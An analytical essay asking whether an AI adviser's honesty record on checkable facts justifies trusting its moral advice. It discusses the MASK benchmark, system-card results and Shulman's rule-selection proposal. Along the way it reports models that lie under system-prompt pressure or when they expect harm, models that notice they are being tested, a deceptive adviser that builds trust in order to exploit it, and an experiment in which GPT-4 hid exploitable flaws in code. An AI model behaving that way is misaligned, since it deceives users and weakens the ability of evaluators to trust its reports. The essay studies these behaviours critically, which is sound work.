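# Does an AI's Honesty on Checkable Questions Justify Trusting Its Moral Advice?

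## What an honesty record shows and what moral advice requires

People ask AI systems both factual and moral questions. These systems run on large language models, programs that learn how to reply to questions from very large amounts of text. Users can often check factual answers later and track how often the system is right, but moral questions have no agreed answers to check against. People disagree about whether a good record on facts is any reason to trust an AI's moral advice. Some think it is. Others think that getting facts right is little evidence of good moral judgement, or worry that a deceptive adviser would build up a good record in order to exploit it later. Still others think nobody should take moral beliefs from an adviser on trust, however good its record.

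Suppose a farm ministry has used the same adviser for three years. Its staff have checked several thousand of the adviser's answers on crop yields, animal disease, the wording of statutes and the likely cost of subsidies. The adviser was usually right, its confidence roughly matched its accuracy, and nobody caught it saying something it had grounds to disbelieve. The minister now asks it how much weight animal suffering should get in public policy. It replies, with reasons, that the suffering of farm animals should count for far more than current law allows.

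When a human adviser of ordinary skill gives the minister reasons, she can mostly judge them for herself without relying on the adviser's honesty record. But finding an argument convincing is evidence for its conclusion only to the extent that a false conclusion would have been harder to argue for. Suppose she starts at even odds on some claim, and a case for it would convince her 90% of the time if the claim were true and 30% of the time if it were false. Being convinced should then raise her confidence to 75%. If an adviser were so persuasive that it could convince her 95% of the time either way, being convinced should leave her at 50%.

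It would help her to have some assurance that the adviser argues only for what it believes. If it convinced her, she would then at least know its view, which may be worth having. A system this persuasive may also know far more than she does, in which case losing her own judgement might matter little. But its honesty would then matter even more, because its knowledge reaches her only through what it tells her.

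### Honesty, accuracy and calibration

Honesty, in the sense the minister needs, means saying what one believes, whether or not it is true, and not trying to create false beliefs in others. Accuracy is the share of an adviser's answers that are true. Calibration is how closely the adviser's stated confidence matches how often it is right. An adviser that sincerely repeats a wrong figure for the national pig herd is honest but inaccurate on that question. An adviser that knows the right figure but gives a lower one to please the minister is dishonest.

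Technical papers also define honesty in other ways. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (Kusuma, Qorib and Ng, 2026) calls a model honest if it answers when its training data contained the answer and replies "I don't know" otherwise, which is closer to calibration. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) counts any statement that a model believes is false as a lie, whether or not the model means to deceive anyone. So the same model could do well on "honesty" in one paper and badly in another.

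A track record is an adviser's scored history of honesty, accuracy and calibration on checkable questions. A question is checkable if someone can verify its answer independently of the adviser, now or later. The independently established answer is the ground truth.

Moral questions vary in how much of them anyone can check. "Should the state ban cages for laying hens?" is a mixed moral question because the answer depends partly on disputed facts that someone could establish, such as how often caged hens break bones and how a ban would change the price of eggs. An adviser with a good record on such facts can help, and much advice that sounds moral is mostly about facts like these. But even if everyone agreed on them, the minister would still have to decide how much a hen's pain counts against a poor family's food bill. That is a pure moral question, one about what is right or valuable that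 stays open once people agree on all the relevant facts. Her original question about animal suffering and public policy is mixed, with a large pure part.

### The Brier score and its missing term

The Brier score is a common way to score stated confidence against results. For each answer, let *p* be the probability the adviser gave that the answer was right, and let *o* be 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The Brier score is the mean of (*p* − *o*)² over all answers. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

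If an AI gives 100 answers with 80% confidence in each, and 80 are right, each right answer adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 to the total and each wrong one adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The total is 80 × 0.04 + 20 × 0.64 = 3.2 + 12.8 = 16, and dividing by 100 gives a score of 0.16.

This adviser is perfectly calibrated but does not score zero, because it gave the same confidence to its 80 right answers and its 20 wrong ones. An adviser that always states the same confidence *p* and is right a fraction *f* of the time scores (*p* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*). The term (*p* − *f*)² measures miscalibration and is zero in this example, so the whole score of 0.16 comes from *f*(1 − *f*). With the same 80 answers right, the adviser would have scored about 0.196 if it had stated 99% confidence and 0.25 if it had stated 50%.

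The minister cannot score her adviser on a pure moral claim, such as the claim that a given amount of suffering in a pig matters at least half as much as the same amount in a human being. If the adviser puts this at 70%, the answer contributes (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the claim is true and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it is false, but there is no agreed value for the outcome, *o*. Philosophers dispute whether there is any moral fact for *o* to record. Even if there is, the minister cannot use it to score the adviser, because no one can establish what it is.

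She could instead set *o* to 1 whenever a majority of an ethics committee agreed with the adviser. She could then calculate the sum, and the result would measure how well the adviser predicts the committee. That might be useful, but it would show that the adviser is well calibrated about morality only if the committee is reliably right about morality, which she would need some way to establish.

### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

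To test a model's honesty, by contrast, the tester has to find out what the model believes and then see whether it will say something else. The test need not compare what the model says with the truth. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) presents a large test of this kind. MASK stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge. The team came from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI.

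Each of the 1,500 examples in MASK starts from a simple proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The tester gives the model a pressure prompt, a human-written scenario in which telling the truth conflicts with another aim. Some scenarios give the model private facts and encourage it to tell the user something different. Others ask it to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, or to supply made-up statistics. The tester then asks about the same proposition three times without the pressure, and adds two related questions for yes-or-no propositions. If these neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. Otherwise, the model has no settled belief on the point, and the tester does not count its reply under pressure as a lie. Another language model extracts the model's answer from each reply, and a program compares the answers.

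A model lies when its statement under pressure differs from its belief, and it is inaccurate when its belief differs from the truth. In the 2025 tests, Ren and colleagues found that among 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). Newer models have long since replaced the ones they tested, but the finding is still a good reason not to treat a score for factual accuracy as a score for honesty.

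Scale Labs' *MASK*, a public leaderboard for a private set of 500 examples, defines the honesty score as one minus the probability of a lie. A model therefore also gets credit when it evades the question or has no settled belief. Scale Labs puts such replies at roughly 25 to 35% across models. If the top-scoring model, at 96.28%, gives them about as often as the rest, it plainly states what it believes in roughly 61 to 71% of cases.

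In the LessWrong discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, a member of the team acknowledged that the test marks lies of omission as evasion rather than lying, although they still manipulate what the user believes. This is a serious gap for the minister, because an adviser could push her towards a view on farm animals by leaving out the two best objections, without stating a falsehood.

MASK also has measurement error. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their verdicts agreed with the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o after its replies, with the pressure removed, whether it had lied, and its answers matched the test's verdicts in 83.6% of cases. These results are decent support for the claim that MASK detects something like lying, but the test is too imprecise for a gap of a point or two between models to mean much.

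Ren and colleagues left out every example whose answer is subjective or widely debated, so a MASK score doesn't cover contested moral questions. The basic method could be applied to them, because it compares *S* with *B* and never uses *T*. A tester could ask a model neutrally how much animal suffering matters, ask again under pressure, and look for a difference. But *B* would be harder to establish. When a model gives the official poverty rate in a neutral setting, it is reasonable to take that as what it believes. On a moral question, it may have learned one acceptable reply and give it everywhere, and the test would score this consistent pretence as honesty.

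### Scores for current models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports the company's own tests of the model. On the public MASK questions, Mythos 5.1 had a lower honesty rate than the Claude models released since Claude Mythos Preview. (According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the Mythos Preview card, that model had the best results of any Claude model tested on nearly every honesty metric.) Anthropic attributes the drop to the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before a conversation. Mythos 5.1 was more likely to write that someone faked the moon landing or that aliens built the pyramids when the system prompt steered it that way. In its written reasoning, it recognised that the claim was false but went along anyway, partly because it judged the request to be "low-harm".

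The model's reason for writing false claims about the moon landing on request seems more telling than the act itself, which some readers will reasonably feel is hardly lying. The model had a belief, and whether it stood by that belief depended partly on how much harm it thought a falsehood would do.

The same card also reports a more favourable result from an automated audit, in which other models put each Claude model through about 4,100 investigations. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more honest than earlier releases. It flattered users less, and it was less likely to claim it had finished work when it had not. The audit mostly tests for misleading behaviour that nobody asked for, whereas MASK puts the model under pressure, so both results can be right. A ministry asking whether this model is honest would have to specify the conditions.

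Current figures for calibration are harder to find. Anthropic's chapter on honesty covers factual errors, MASK, bias towards the model's own outputs and the copying of answers, but it has no section on calibration and reports no Brier score. The closest result it gives is for AA-Omniscience, a quiz across 41 topics in which the model must answer from memory or decline. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores -1, and declining scores 0. Mythos 5.1 averaged 0.57, slightly below its predecessor Mythos 5 (within the margin of error) and above all other Claude models. It declined less often than Mythos 5 and so gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

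This is a calibration score only in a rough sense. Under these rules, a model scores best by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 50%, so the score rewards it for knowing whether it is past that threshold but not for telling 60% from 95%. Two models that would be very different advisers to a ministry could both score 0.57, one by answering 57% of the questions correctly and declining the rest, and the other by never declining and getting 21.5% wrong.

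Anthropic has since released a successor, Claude Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's findings from an exercise in which teams of experts used the model on difficult scientific problems. Anthropic judged it highly capable at supporting literature review and computation but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" and to the relative importance of technical details. This is a qualitative judgment from one exercise, so it is only weak evidence. But giving moral advice is more like judging how much something matters than like recalling facts, and in this exercise the model was worse at judging what matters.

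### Four steps from record to trust

To get from the ministry's file of checked answers to trusting the adviser about animals, the minister has to accept four claims:

1. The adviser was honest on the questions that people checked.
2. It is honest on moral questions.
3. Its moral beliefs are sound.
4. It stays honest when the stakes rise.

She needs all four steps to hold. If she gave each a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the whole chain would have about a 66% chance (0.9⁴), and 90% looks too high for some of them.

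Even on the checked questions, establishing honesty takes more than a long run of correct answers. A dishonest adviser that expects users to check will also answer correctly, because they would stop trusting it if they caught it lying. An honest adviser can be distinguished from a dishonest one by how it behaves when the truth is against its own interests or unwelcome to the user, and a file of routine queries about subsidies may contain few such cases. This is why tests such as MASK put models under pressure to lie, and why the ministry's several thousand answers may be weaker evidence of honesty than they seem.

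Whether honesty on facts carries over to moral questions is an empirical question, but it is hard to study because the minister cannot check the adviser's answers where she most needs to. Wang and colleagues argue that honesty matters most where people cannot verify the answer. They therefore tested lie-detection methods that could learn from unrelated material, such as general true and false statements, but not from labelled examples of the lies they had to detect. The minister is in the same position with a pure moral question. She can study how the adviser behaves elsewhere, but she will never have a set of moral answers marked true and false to check it against.

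Suppose she is now sure that the adviser tells her what it really believes about pigs. An honest adviser with bad values will sincerely report those bad values. Her staff can check its factual beliefs against the ground truth, but they have no ground truth for purely moral questions, so the claim that its moral beliefs are sound needs support from something other than its honesty. Of the four claims, this seems to be the one with the least direct support from the record.

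A model's honesty can also depend on the stakes. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues used two versions of multiple-choice questions, one neutral and one implying that the user meant to do harm with the answer. They selected questions that Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from 2025, answered correctly in the neutral version and wrongly in the other. Because they selected for this pattern and blocked the model from refusing, the experiment does not measure how common the behaviour is. It does show that the same model can answer the same question truthfully or falsely, depending on what it expects to follow from the answer. Sonnet 3.7 gave false answers when the prompt implied a lot of harm, unlike Mythos 5.1, which did so when it thought little harm would follow.

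In both cases a judgement about harm seems to have affected whether the model spoke truthfully, and such judgements are partly moral. The four claims are therefore less separate than the list suggests. An adviser that believed, wrongly or rightly, that factory farming is a catastrophe might also conclude that misleading a minister was justified if it helped end it. It would have had no reason to act on that conclusion while answering three years of questions about crop yields.

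Testers also can't learn how a model behaves when the stakes are high just by raising them in a test, if the model can tell that it is a test. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), no other recent Claude model has voiced suspicion of a test as often as Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted twin, Fable 5.2. In Anthropic's view, test results are a less certain guide to the two models' real-world behaviour as a result. The ministry's file has the same weakness if the adviser could guess which of its answers the staff would check.

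## The case for extending trust from checkable questions to moral ones

In a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman, who researches the long-run effects of AI, proposed using checkable questions to find out which ways of reasoning work. An AI that reasons in those ways would then take on questions nobody can check. The minister would be trusting its answer about pigs because the same method had a good record on matters like crop yields.

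The proposal responds to a general difficulty in training AI. The technical post *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* explains that developers can train a model only on questions people can answer. A model trained on human answers about the moral weight of a pig's pain would learn to repeat what people already think. But developers can train a model to follow a rule of reasoning on any subject, as long as someone can tell whether it followed the rule.

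### From written rules to moral answers

Developers would begin by writing the rules in plain language. Shulman borrows this step from constitutional AI, an Anthropic training method in which developers write principles, such as that the AI should not lie, and a model judges which of two replies fits a principle better. People can check those judgements case by case. Shulman's rules would be about reasoning. An AI might have to accept whatever follows logically from premises it already accepts, and ask whether an argument would still seem good if the political sides were swapped. In statistical work, it might have to write down its hypothesis before looking at the data or, failing that, run every reasonable version of the analysis and report all the results.

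Rules like these have helped human researchers. According to Shulman, only about half of the studies in prestigious journals hold up when others repeat them, and the failures are often due to biases in what gets reported and published. Registered Reports, which a journal accepts or rejects before the results are known, hold up roughly as often as they should.

Next, developers would score AIs that follow different sets of rules on questions with known answers, and keep a small set of simple rules that does well. They would then look for weaknesses in those rules by training an AI to deceive people while obeying every one. Shulman mentions an early experiment of this kind by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The team had GPT-4 write programs with hidden flaws that an attacker could exploit, and tested procedures for getting correct programs while keeping the flaws out. They made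 some progress but didn't catch every flaw. Ideally, even an AI far cleverer than its examiners would fail under the rules if it tried to deceive them and succeed if it told the truth.

Finally, an AI would apply the surviving rules to harder topics, including moral ones. Some would carry over easily. For example, the minister could ask whether her adviser's argument about pigs would still convince it if the animals were dogs, or if the conclusion suited the meat industry. Writing down a hypothesis in advance has no obvious counterpart for a pure moral question, but she could ask the adviser to commit to its moral principles before working out what they imply for farm policy.

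In the interview, Shulman also suggests catching the lies of omission that the MASK honesty test misses by checking what readers come to believe about matters with known answers. A newspaper can mislead readers using only true statements, for example by reporting one crime after another by members of the same group. The ministry could give the adviser's briefing on farm animals to some readers and then quiz them on how often caged hens break bones and what a ban would cost. If they did worse than people who had read nothing, the briefing misled them. An omitted moral objection would be harder to detect, but the staff could at least test whether readers can state the objections that critics actually make.

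In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog describes a version of the plan for much more capable systems. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs, each with its own "epistemic constitution", or broad approach to reasoning. The constitutions might differ in how much weight they give to intuitions about particular cases or general principles, and to simplicity or fit with the data. People would test which constitution does best in areas such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then put their philosophical questions to the AIs that follow it and trust the answers. Bentham's Bulldog considers this arguably the most promising plan for getting good philosophy out of AI.

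### Why Shulman wants few rules

A long enough rule book could list the right answer to every test question. An AI that followed it would score perfectly, but its score would not show how it would handle a new question. Shulman therefore wants as few rules as possible, and simple ones, so that nobody can tailor them to the answers they want.

A short list of rules matters even more for moral questions than for checkable ones. Suppose someone adds a rule that an animal's suffering counts for a hundredth of a human being's. The rule changes no answer about crop yields or the wording of statutes, so it can't lower the scores on checkable questions. Keeping the list short and the rules general leaves less room for such an addition.

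The same example shows that the scoring can only distinguish between rules that lead to different answers on checkable questions. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that constitutions might differ in how they generalise from empirical evidence to non-empirical questions. That difference matters a great deal for moral advice, but it's hard to see which checkable question would test it. If two AIs forecast equally well and differ only in how much weight they give to intuitions about particular cases when reasoning about ethics, their scores will be the same.

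### Forecasting later science from the data of 1900

Shulman would also test the rules on questions that are closer to philosophy. He asks whether an AI with all the data available in 1900 could forecast quantum mechanics or modern AI. The evidence of the time did not settle such questions, which makes them a little like moral questions, but today anyone can look up the answers. If an AI following the chosen rules got many of them right, that would be evidence that the rules work when data are limited.

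A modern model can't take this test, because its training text covers the twentieth century. Telling it to behave as if its knowledge stopped earlier does not reliably remove what it learned later, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026). Testers need models trained only on old text. One of the largest is Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Its developers trained it on 260 billion tokens, or fragments of words, from English texts published before 1930. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, they discuss a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

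*The Einstein Test*, an opinion article, sets out a formal procedure for such trials. Developers first submit their system's design and training procedure. An expert committee then picks a historical breakthrough, and the testers supply a dataset of everything known up to that point, excluding all later knowledge.

Later text is hard to exclude from a historical model's training data. According to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version of GPT-1900, a small model built to know only the world before 1900, includes some later data. Its developer trained a separate version without it. Leaks are also easy to mistake for insight. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested historical models on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 and treated a right answer about an event after a model's cutoff as a sign that later text had leaked into its training. In Shulman's test, the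 same answer would count as a successful forecast. Testers might tell the two apart by checking whether the model also knows names and dates that nobody could have worked out in advance.

An early attempt is still a long way from forecasting new physics. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to explain why observations such as the photoelectric effect don't fit the physics it was trained on. It scored 0.58 on a physics evaluation, and a later version did better. The developer chose the point in training at which the score peaked, which inflates the reported score. The model is also given the observation, and explaining why old physics can't account for it is much easier than forecasting the new physics.

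*LLMs can't jump* (Tom Zahavy, 2026) argues that generative AI lacks a mechanism for generating new explanatory hypotheses, which matters most where observations are scarce. If this is right, a model could fail the 1900 test whatever rules it followed. Historical models may also fail because they are small and were trained on so little text. We would therefore learn little about the rules from a failure. A success would be more informative, but it would come from a far weaker system than the minister's adviser.

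Shulman himself raises the further problem that there is only one history. Developers can collect millions of nearly independent predictions about small matters, such as what will happen to each of a million workers next year. But large events are connected, so training an AI on the right answers about quantum mechanics also gives it a strong hint about nuclear weapons.

With so few independent tests, a bad set of rules can easily win by luck. Suppose developers compare 20 useless sets, so that an AI following any of them is guessing, and the test has five independent yes-or-no questions. Each set has a 1 in 32 chance of a perfect score, so the chance that at least one of the 20 gets a perfect score is about 47%. With 200 sets, at least one perfect score is almost certain. This is another reason to prefer short lists of simple rules, because there are fewer of them to try.

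### What people know without being able to check

The proposal assumes that reasoning can reach truths that nobody can verify. Bentham's Bulldog argues that it plainly can, because people already know many such truths. For example, they know that stars still exist after moving beyond the edge of the visible universe, and that the universe is billions of years old and did not appear five minutes ago with false signs of age. Bentham's Bulldog also claims to know some philosophical truths, such as that average utilitarianism, which judges outcomes by average well-being, is mistaken.

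The example of the stars supports the proposal less than it seems to. Tested theories about light and the expansion of space imply that nothing special happens to a star when it passes out of view, but no tested theory implies anything comparable about how much a pig's pain matters.

Average utilitarianism is a better example, because it implies that a world full of people in agony would improve if someone added more people in slightly less agony. Most people who hear this think it counts heavily against the theory, even without a ground truth to check. If they are right, argument can at least rule out some moral views. But the argument depends on judging the implication absurd, and success at forecasting doesn't obviously supply that kind of judgement.

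Bentham's Bulldog also draws an analogy with evolution. Natural selection rewarded people for surviving and reproducing, which gave them constant feedback on practical matters and none on whether their philosophy was true. It still produced a general ability to reason, which led people to some philosophical knowledge. Developers can aim at clear thinking more directly than evolution did, so they should be able to build AIs that are better at philosophy than people.

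This analogy gives some reason for optimism, but how much depends on how good people are at moral philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that philosophers are "very far from converging" on the hardest questions. The same evolved ability has produced both committed Kantians and utilitarians, so AIs selected on practical feedback might end up just as divided.

Evolution also gave people the capacity to feel pain, and an AI that feels nothing might not see what is bad about it. Bentham's Bulldog replies that AIs pick up human intuitions from human text, and that current models already agree that pointless agony is bad. That may be enough for easy cases. But people disagree about others, such as how much a pig's pain matters, and an AI that learns from human intuitions will pick up conflicting ones. Bentham's Bulldog also replies that if moral insight requires consciousness, people should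 build conscious AIs to do the moral thinking, though that would raise the moral question of how to treat them.

Shulman's historical argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on a claim about pure moral knowledge. He points out that many past moral errors relied on false nonmoral claims. Defenders of the divine right of kings claimed that God had given monarchs a mandate. People who wanted to keep women out of a profession argued that women didn't want to enter it, but if that were true, there would have been no point in barring them. Others predicted harms to society that were not real. An adviser that was good at facts and logic, and that nobody could pay to reach a convenient conclusion, would have exposed these claims.

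The minister's case could easily be similar. If current law gives hens little protection partly because legislators believed that birds barely feel pain, an adviser with a good factual record could weaken the case for the law by correcting that belief, without any special moral skill. The effect of the correction depends on whether the false belief was a reason for the law or an excuse for it. People who bar women from a profession because they want to keep the jobs for men can drop one false claim and find another. Even so, a practice must become harder to defend as people run out of excuses for it.

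Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, asked Shulman for a moral controversy that AI might resolve today. Shulman was reluctant to name one because any example would offend somebody, so he turned to the past. Past cases are a problem because his listeners already agree on the answers. He says we have liked how society's values changed as it came to understand the world better, but we are judging those changes by the values they produced.

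Bentham's Bulldog puts the odds at about 60% that people could, at least in principle, create AIs able to answer important moral questions correctly. This estimate is a personal judgement, not a calculation, and it leaves open when such AIs might arrive. If there is a 40% chance that nobody can build such an AI, the minister should be at most 60% sure that her adviser is one, however good its record.

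### What candour is worth without moral knowledge

An honest adviser may be useful on moral questions even if it has no special insight into them, because it should admit that it has none. If the minister asks how much weight animal suffering deserves and the adviser has no good grounds for an answer, honesty requires it to tell her so. She would then know that the question is still open and be less likely to mistake a fluent essay for expertise.

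Shulman makes a related point about questions that data can't fully settle. If the most reasonable view is that a claim is 70% likely to be true, people who find it convenient will tend to act as if it were certain, while their opponents act as if it were certainly false. An adviser that honestly reports 70% would be a large improvement on both. He is thinking mainly of disputed facts, but the minister faces the same pressures on moral questions, from both farmers and animal charities.

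An adviser can be candid in this way only if it knows the limits of its own knowledge. If it wrongly believes it has worked out the moral weight of pigs, it will say so sincerely, and its honesty will make the mistake more persuasive. A good calibration record shows that it can recognise its ignorance about crop yields, where people have been able to correct it, but doesn't show whether it can do the same without correction.

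An AI adviser may also admit ignorance out of habit, because its developers trained it to say that reasonable people disagree whenever a moral topic comes up. The minister can learn from such an admission only if she sees the adviser's confidence vary from one moral question to another. If it is nearly certain that torturing animals for fun is wrong but has little confidence in any exact comparison between a pig's pain and a person's, its doubt is some evidence that the comparison is uncertain.

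### Whether the same reasoning works on both kinds of question

Even if all of this is right, the plan could still fail, because the rules that work best on checkable questions might not work best on moral ones. Bentham's Bulldog accepts this possibility. Good reasoning about checkable matters may mostly mean finding simple theories that fit the data. Good moral reasoning may also require the right starting intuitions, and careful reasoning would not make up for the wrong ones.

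A preference for simple theories works well in physics but could go wrong in ethics. In physics, a theory that is too simple soon makes false predictions, and scientists drop it. The moral theory that only pleasure and pain matter is very simple, and the theory that nothing matters is even simpler, but no experiment will refute either. The main objection to them is that many people find their implications unacceptable, and the competing AIs are supposed to differ on how much weight to give such reactions. A preference for simplicity could therefore lead an AI to an extreme moral view without affecting its scores on checkable questions.

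Moral reasoning and reasoning about checkable questions arguably have a lot in common. Consistency, attention to objections and resistance to wishful thinking help with both, and some philosophers argue that philosophy is itself a science. People who are good at philosophy are often good at technical work too, but many people who do excellent, very careful technical work are poor philosophers. Researchers can also explain in some detail how experiments and statistics lead to knowledge, while nobody has an equally good account of how philosophers make progress. It would be a little surprising if the same short list of rules were best for both.

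Bentham's Bulldog replies that the plan gets us "about as close as we can get" to the right answers. If we can't trust AIs on philosophy even when they reason superbly everywhere else, it is hard to see what could assure us that an AI had reached the right answers.

The plan may not be the best available. One reader of the essay objected that, besides extrapolating from success on checkable questions, people can examine whether the rules look like sensible ways to think about ethics, and can try to correct for the differences between checkable and moral questions. Bentham's Bulldog's essay also describes a method in which philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, those AIs grade the next generation, and so on. This method relies on graders recognising philosophy better than their own, which is also open to doubt, but it tests moral reasoning directly. The essay recommends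 using several methods and trusting the answers on which they agree.

Even if Shulman's plan were the best one, it might not be good enough. Suppose an adviser picked at random has a 10% chance of having sound moral beliefs, and one picked by the plan has a 30% chance. The plan would triple the minister's chance of getting a sound adviser, but there would still be a 70% chance that the adviser's moral beliefs were unsound.

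The minister has to decide somehow, and her own moral beliefs may be no better than the AI's. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that AIs will probably be closer to the right moral answers than people are, even if they don't reach them. If so, the best available adviser could deserve more weight than her own opinion. A score on checkable questions can't confirm this directly, because we don't know the right moral answers and so can't measure who is closer to them. But there may be indirect support. For instance, AIs may be free of some known human biases, such as the tendency to react in much the same way to the suffering of a thousand hens and of a billion.

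How good an AI's moral advice needs to be depends on what people intend to do with it. If the minister treats the adviser as one voice among several, a modest improvement over the alternatives may be enough. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) goes much further and proposes giving AIs most high-stakes decisions once they are "aligned, coherent, and well-tested". People would then need good evidence that the AIs' moral judgement is sound, but so far the plan tests their judgement only on non-moral questions.

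## The case that factual accuracy says little about moral judgement

Suppose the minister now has two advisers that are equally good at logic. They gave the same answers, with the same stated confidence, to several thousand questions about crops, disease and statutes, so they have the same Brier score. She asks them about a policy that would give people 10 units of benefit and cause animals 100 units of suffering, and they agree on both figures. One, the low-weight adviser, treats a unit of animal suffering as cancelling 0.01 units of human benefit. It calculates the policy's net value as 10 − 100 × 0.01 = +9 and recommends it. The other, the high-weight adviser, uses 0.5 instead of 0.01, gets 10 − 100 × 0.5 = −40, and advises against the policy.

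The verdict changes at a weight of 0.1, and the ministry's files contain no evidence about whether the right weight is above or below that. Several more years of questions about crop yields wouldn't provide any, as long as the advisers kept agreeing on the answers.

The minister can't easily settle the matter by averaging the two weights, because the policy's value depends on which average she uses. The ordinary average is 0.255, which gives the policy a value of −15.5. But the weights differ by a factor of 50, and people often prefer the geometric mean for quantities that far apart. That is about 0.07, which gives roughly +3. She can't tell from the advisers' records which average to use.

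The records in the example are equal by assumption, so the example doesn't show that factual and moral skill are unrelated. Two surgeons with the same exam marks can differ in surgical skill, even if surgeons with better marks generally operate better. A hospital can check whether marks predict surgical skill by counting how many patients recover, but to check whether good forecasters tend to give good moral advice, the minister would have to score the moral advice.

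### McGrath's missing independent check

Philosophers have discussed the same problem for human advisers. Sarah McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton, compared moral advisers with weather forecasters in *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast. If a weather app predicts rain in the next half hour, its user can go outside and look, without knowing any meteorology or consulting a second app. Customers can likewise tell a good cobbler by whether his shoes are comfortable and last a long time, whatever his theory of shoemaking. *Ethical Expertise and Moral Authority* similarly argues that we become sceptical of experts in general when their claims turn out false, which assumes that someone can check the claims against evidence.

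McGrath then asks how anyone could choose between Peter Singer, a utilitarian who thinks a creature's moral status depends on whether it can suffer, and Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian with a very different theory. We have to use our own moral judgement to say who gets more answers right, so the check isn't independent. Someone with a terrible sense of direction can still find a good navigator by seeing who reaches the destination, but Pierson pointed out that someone with bad moral judgement will tend to pick moral experts who share it.

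Ben Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, discusses the version of the argument in McGrath's earlier papers. It runs roughly as follows:

1. To identify experts on a disputed subject, we need either an "independent check" that is not itself seriously disputed, or agreement among the people who have studied the subject most.
2. Disputed moral questions have no such check.
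3. The people who have studied them most do not agree.
4. So we can't identify moral experts, even if there are some.

McGrath thinks moral questions have right answers and that some people may be much better than others at finding them. She concludes only that we can't tell who those people are.

The least contested premise is that moral philosophers disagree. McGrath says that if they had a breakthrough and all came to agree, we might think we could tell who the experts were. Agreement among AI advisers would be weaker evidence of expertise, since they may agree only because they learned from much the same texts.

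McGrath herself qualifies the claim that moral questions have no independent check. She thinks the difference from other subjects is one of degree, because immoral policies tend to make things go worse, and unrest is some evidence that a society is unjust. *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics* argues that hospital ethicists can become experts, but that their prospects depend on adequate feedback on their advice. The minister should expect less feedback about farm animals than about people, because hens can't protest against an unjust policy as people can.

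The minister could also look at her past disagreements with an adviser. McGrath suggests that if you have usually come round to someone's view after further thought or experience, it may be reasonable to expect that person to be right the next time you disagree. But a very persuasive adviser would build up the same history by winning arguments, so she should give more weight to cases where she changed her mind without the adviser's help.

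Pierson and Gibert also asked about moral reformers. Jeremy Bentham was ahead of his time on animals and John Stuart Mill on women, and both were utilitarians. McGrath accepted that a long list of such successes would count in favour of utilitarianism, though one would have to compare it with the record of Kantians and others. This gives the minister some reason to lean towards the high-weight adviser. However, as with Shulman's past cases, we count Bentham as a success because we now agree with him.

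The premise that we need an independent check or expert agreement is more open to dispute. Sherman argues that we can often discredit a moral judge without knowing the right answers. In reply to the philosopher Nathan King, McGrath came to accept that abolitionists had good reason to think themselves better judges of slavery than their opponents, because money from the slave trade had skewed their opponents' judgement. Financial interests distort views on other subjects, so it was reasonable to expect them to distort moral views too, even though nobody had independently checked that they do. Sherman makes a similar case about dogmatism. Someone who refuses to consider that he may be wrong could still be right, but if he is wrong, he will almost certainly stay wrong.

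A factual record can help reveal such faults. Suppose the low-weight adviser had repeatedly understated disease on farms owned by its developer's customers. The minister would have good reason to discount its advice on the value of animals. In the example, though, the advisers have identical records, so any fault that showed up in one record would show up in the other. A bias that affected only moral weights, such as one learned from texts written mostly by people who eat meat, would not show up in forecasts of crop yields.

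### Whether skill at moral argument is enough

Perhaps the minister could judge an adviser by its skills instead of its results. Singer proposes that a moral expert is someone who reasons logically, understands moral concepts, knows the main ethical theories and the relevant facts, and has time to think. McGrath objects that undergraduates who paid attention in an introductory course would nearly qualify. Many philosophy professors meet the criteria as fully as anyone could, yet they disagree with each other about all kinds of moral questions.

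Jakob Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, argues that skill in moral reasoning makes people's moral judgements more reliable. He starts with someone who is deciding how much to give to charity and first thinks about similar cases, looks for biases in her own thinking and talks to people she respects. She expects this to make her more likely to reach the right answer, or there would be no point in doing it. Moral philosophers do much more of this than other people, and they also know the literature and face objections from colleagues. Lohmar therefore thinks they are more reliable than the average person, even when both know the same empirical facts.

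Disagreement among professors is weaker evidence against their having better moral judgement than average than it seems. If two philosophers each get 70% of yes-or-no moral questions right, and their errors are independent, they will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). On the same assumption, two people who each get 55% right will disagree 49.5% of the time. So frequent disagreement suggests that philosophers are not highly reliable, but it hardly shows that they are no better than average. Lohmar doesn't claim much more. He thinks moral philosophers may be comparable to economists and psychologists, and less reliable in their field than doctors and engineers are in theirs.

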